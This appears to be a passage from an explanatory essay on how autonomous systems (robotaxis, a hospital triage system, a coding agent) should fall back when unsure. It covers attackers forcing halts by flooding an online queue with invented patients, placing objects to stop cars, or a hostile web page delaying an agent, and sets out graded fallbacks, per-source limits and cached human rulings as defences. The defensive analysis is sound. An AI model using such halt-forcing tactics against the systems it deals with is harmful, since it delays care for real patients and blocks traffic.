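The answers suggest that the car should pull over before asking for help, but it should stop in its lane if a person may be in front of it, because a collision can't be undone. If an unfamiliar object is beside the road, the car can usually slow down and keep watching it, and wait at the kerb if it needs advice. People can still force the car to halt, but other drivers can then get past it.

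For the triage system, stopping is safe only if someone else makes the decision. Suppose a nurse can assess 20 patients an hour, and the system normally refers 12. An attacker who submits more than 8 confusing cases an hour through an online form creates a growing backlog. A patient with unusual but serious symptoms may then wait too long if the system puts unfamiliar cases at the end of the queue, while putting them first moves the attacker's invented patients ahead of real ones.

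A hospital can limit this attack by keeping a separate nurse for people who come in person, since an attacker can't fill a waiting room as easily as an online queue. Online patients would still be at risk during an attack, so the system should tell them how long they may have to wait and which symptoms mean they should call an ambulance, instead of just reporting that it can't assess them.

For the coding agent, the best default depends on the action. Edits to a separate copy of the files are easy to undo, so the agent can carry on when it is unsure and let the developer review the result. Before deleting a database or sending a message, the agent should wait for an answer, even if the user is away. A hostile web page could then delay only the risky steps. The agent also needs a safe point at which to stop, because halting halfway through a database update may leave the data unusable.

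### Three ways to limit forced halts

A graded fallback replaces a single stop with several steps, such as slowing down, creeping forward and pulling over. One example is the shrinking safety margin that Wan and colleagues suggested for the car stopped by two boxes. With firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs almost 6 metres to stop from 30 kilometres an hour, but only about 40 centimetres from 8. (These distances leave out the time the car takes to react.)

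A graded response may be too mild. A child may be behind one of the boxes, or what looks like a puddle may be a flooded road. An attacker could also learn which objects make the car slow down without stopping, and use one to hide a real hazard. Graded responses therefore suit cases where moving slowly gives the system more information and leaves time to stop. They are much less useful for an agent about to delete a file, because deletion has no equivalent of driving slowly.

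Limits per source, such as a cap on each account's open cases, suit online services that can identify their users. For example, a triage system could allow each registered patient one open case.

On the road, the nearest equivalent to a source is a location, and limiting how many warnings are heeded at one location could be dangerous. Twenty halts at the same corner may mean that someone has left a strange object there or that the road has collapsed. A car that ignored the twenty-first warning would be most likely to drive on where the danger was greatest. The same can happen online when a patient reports a real emergency after several false ones. When the limit is reached, it is safer to change who reviews the case or reroute other cars than to cancel the warning.

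When a system remembers a human's answer, it can reuse it in later cases of the same kind. If 12 robotaxis an hour pass an odd but harmless object and each sends a request about it, staff receive 288 requests a day, but they receive only one if the fleet remembers the first answer for a day. This also makes repeated attacks with the same object almost pointless, provided the conditions under which a learner runs out of unfamiliar inputs hold.

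But a remembered ruling can be wrong or go out of date. A reviewer may approve an empty cardboard box in the morning, and someone may put a concrete block in it at noon. If the ruling lasted a day, up to 288 cars could pass the box before anyone checked again. If it lasted an hour, at most about 12 cars would pass, and staff would receive 24 requests a day. The fleet could also drop the ruling early if the object moved or changed shape, but an attacker could then nudge the box every few minutes to trigger new requests.
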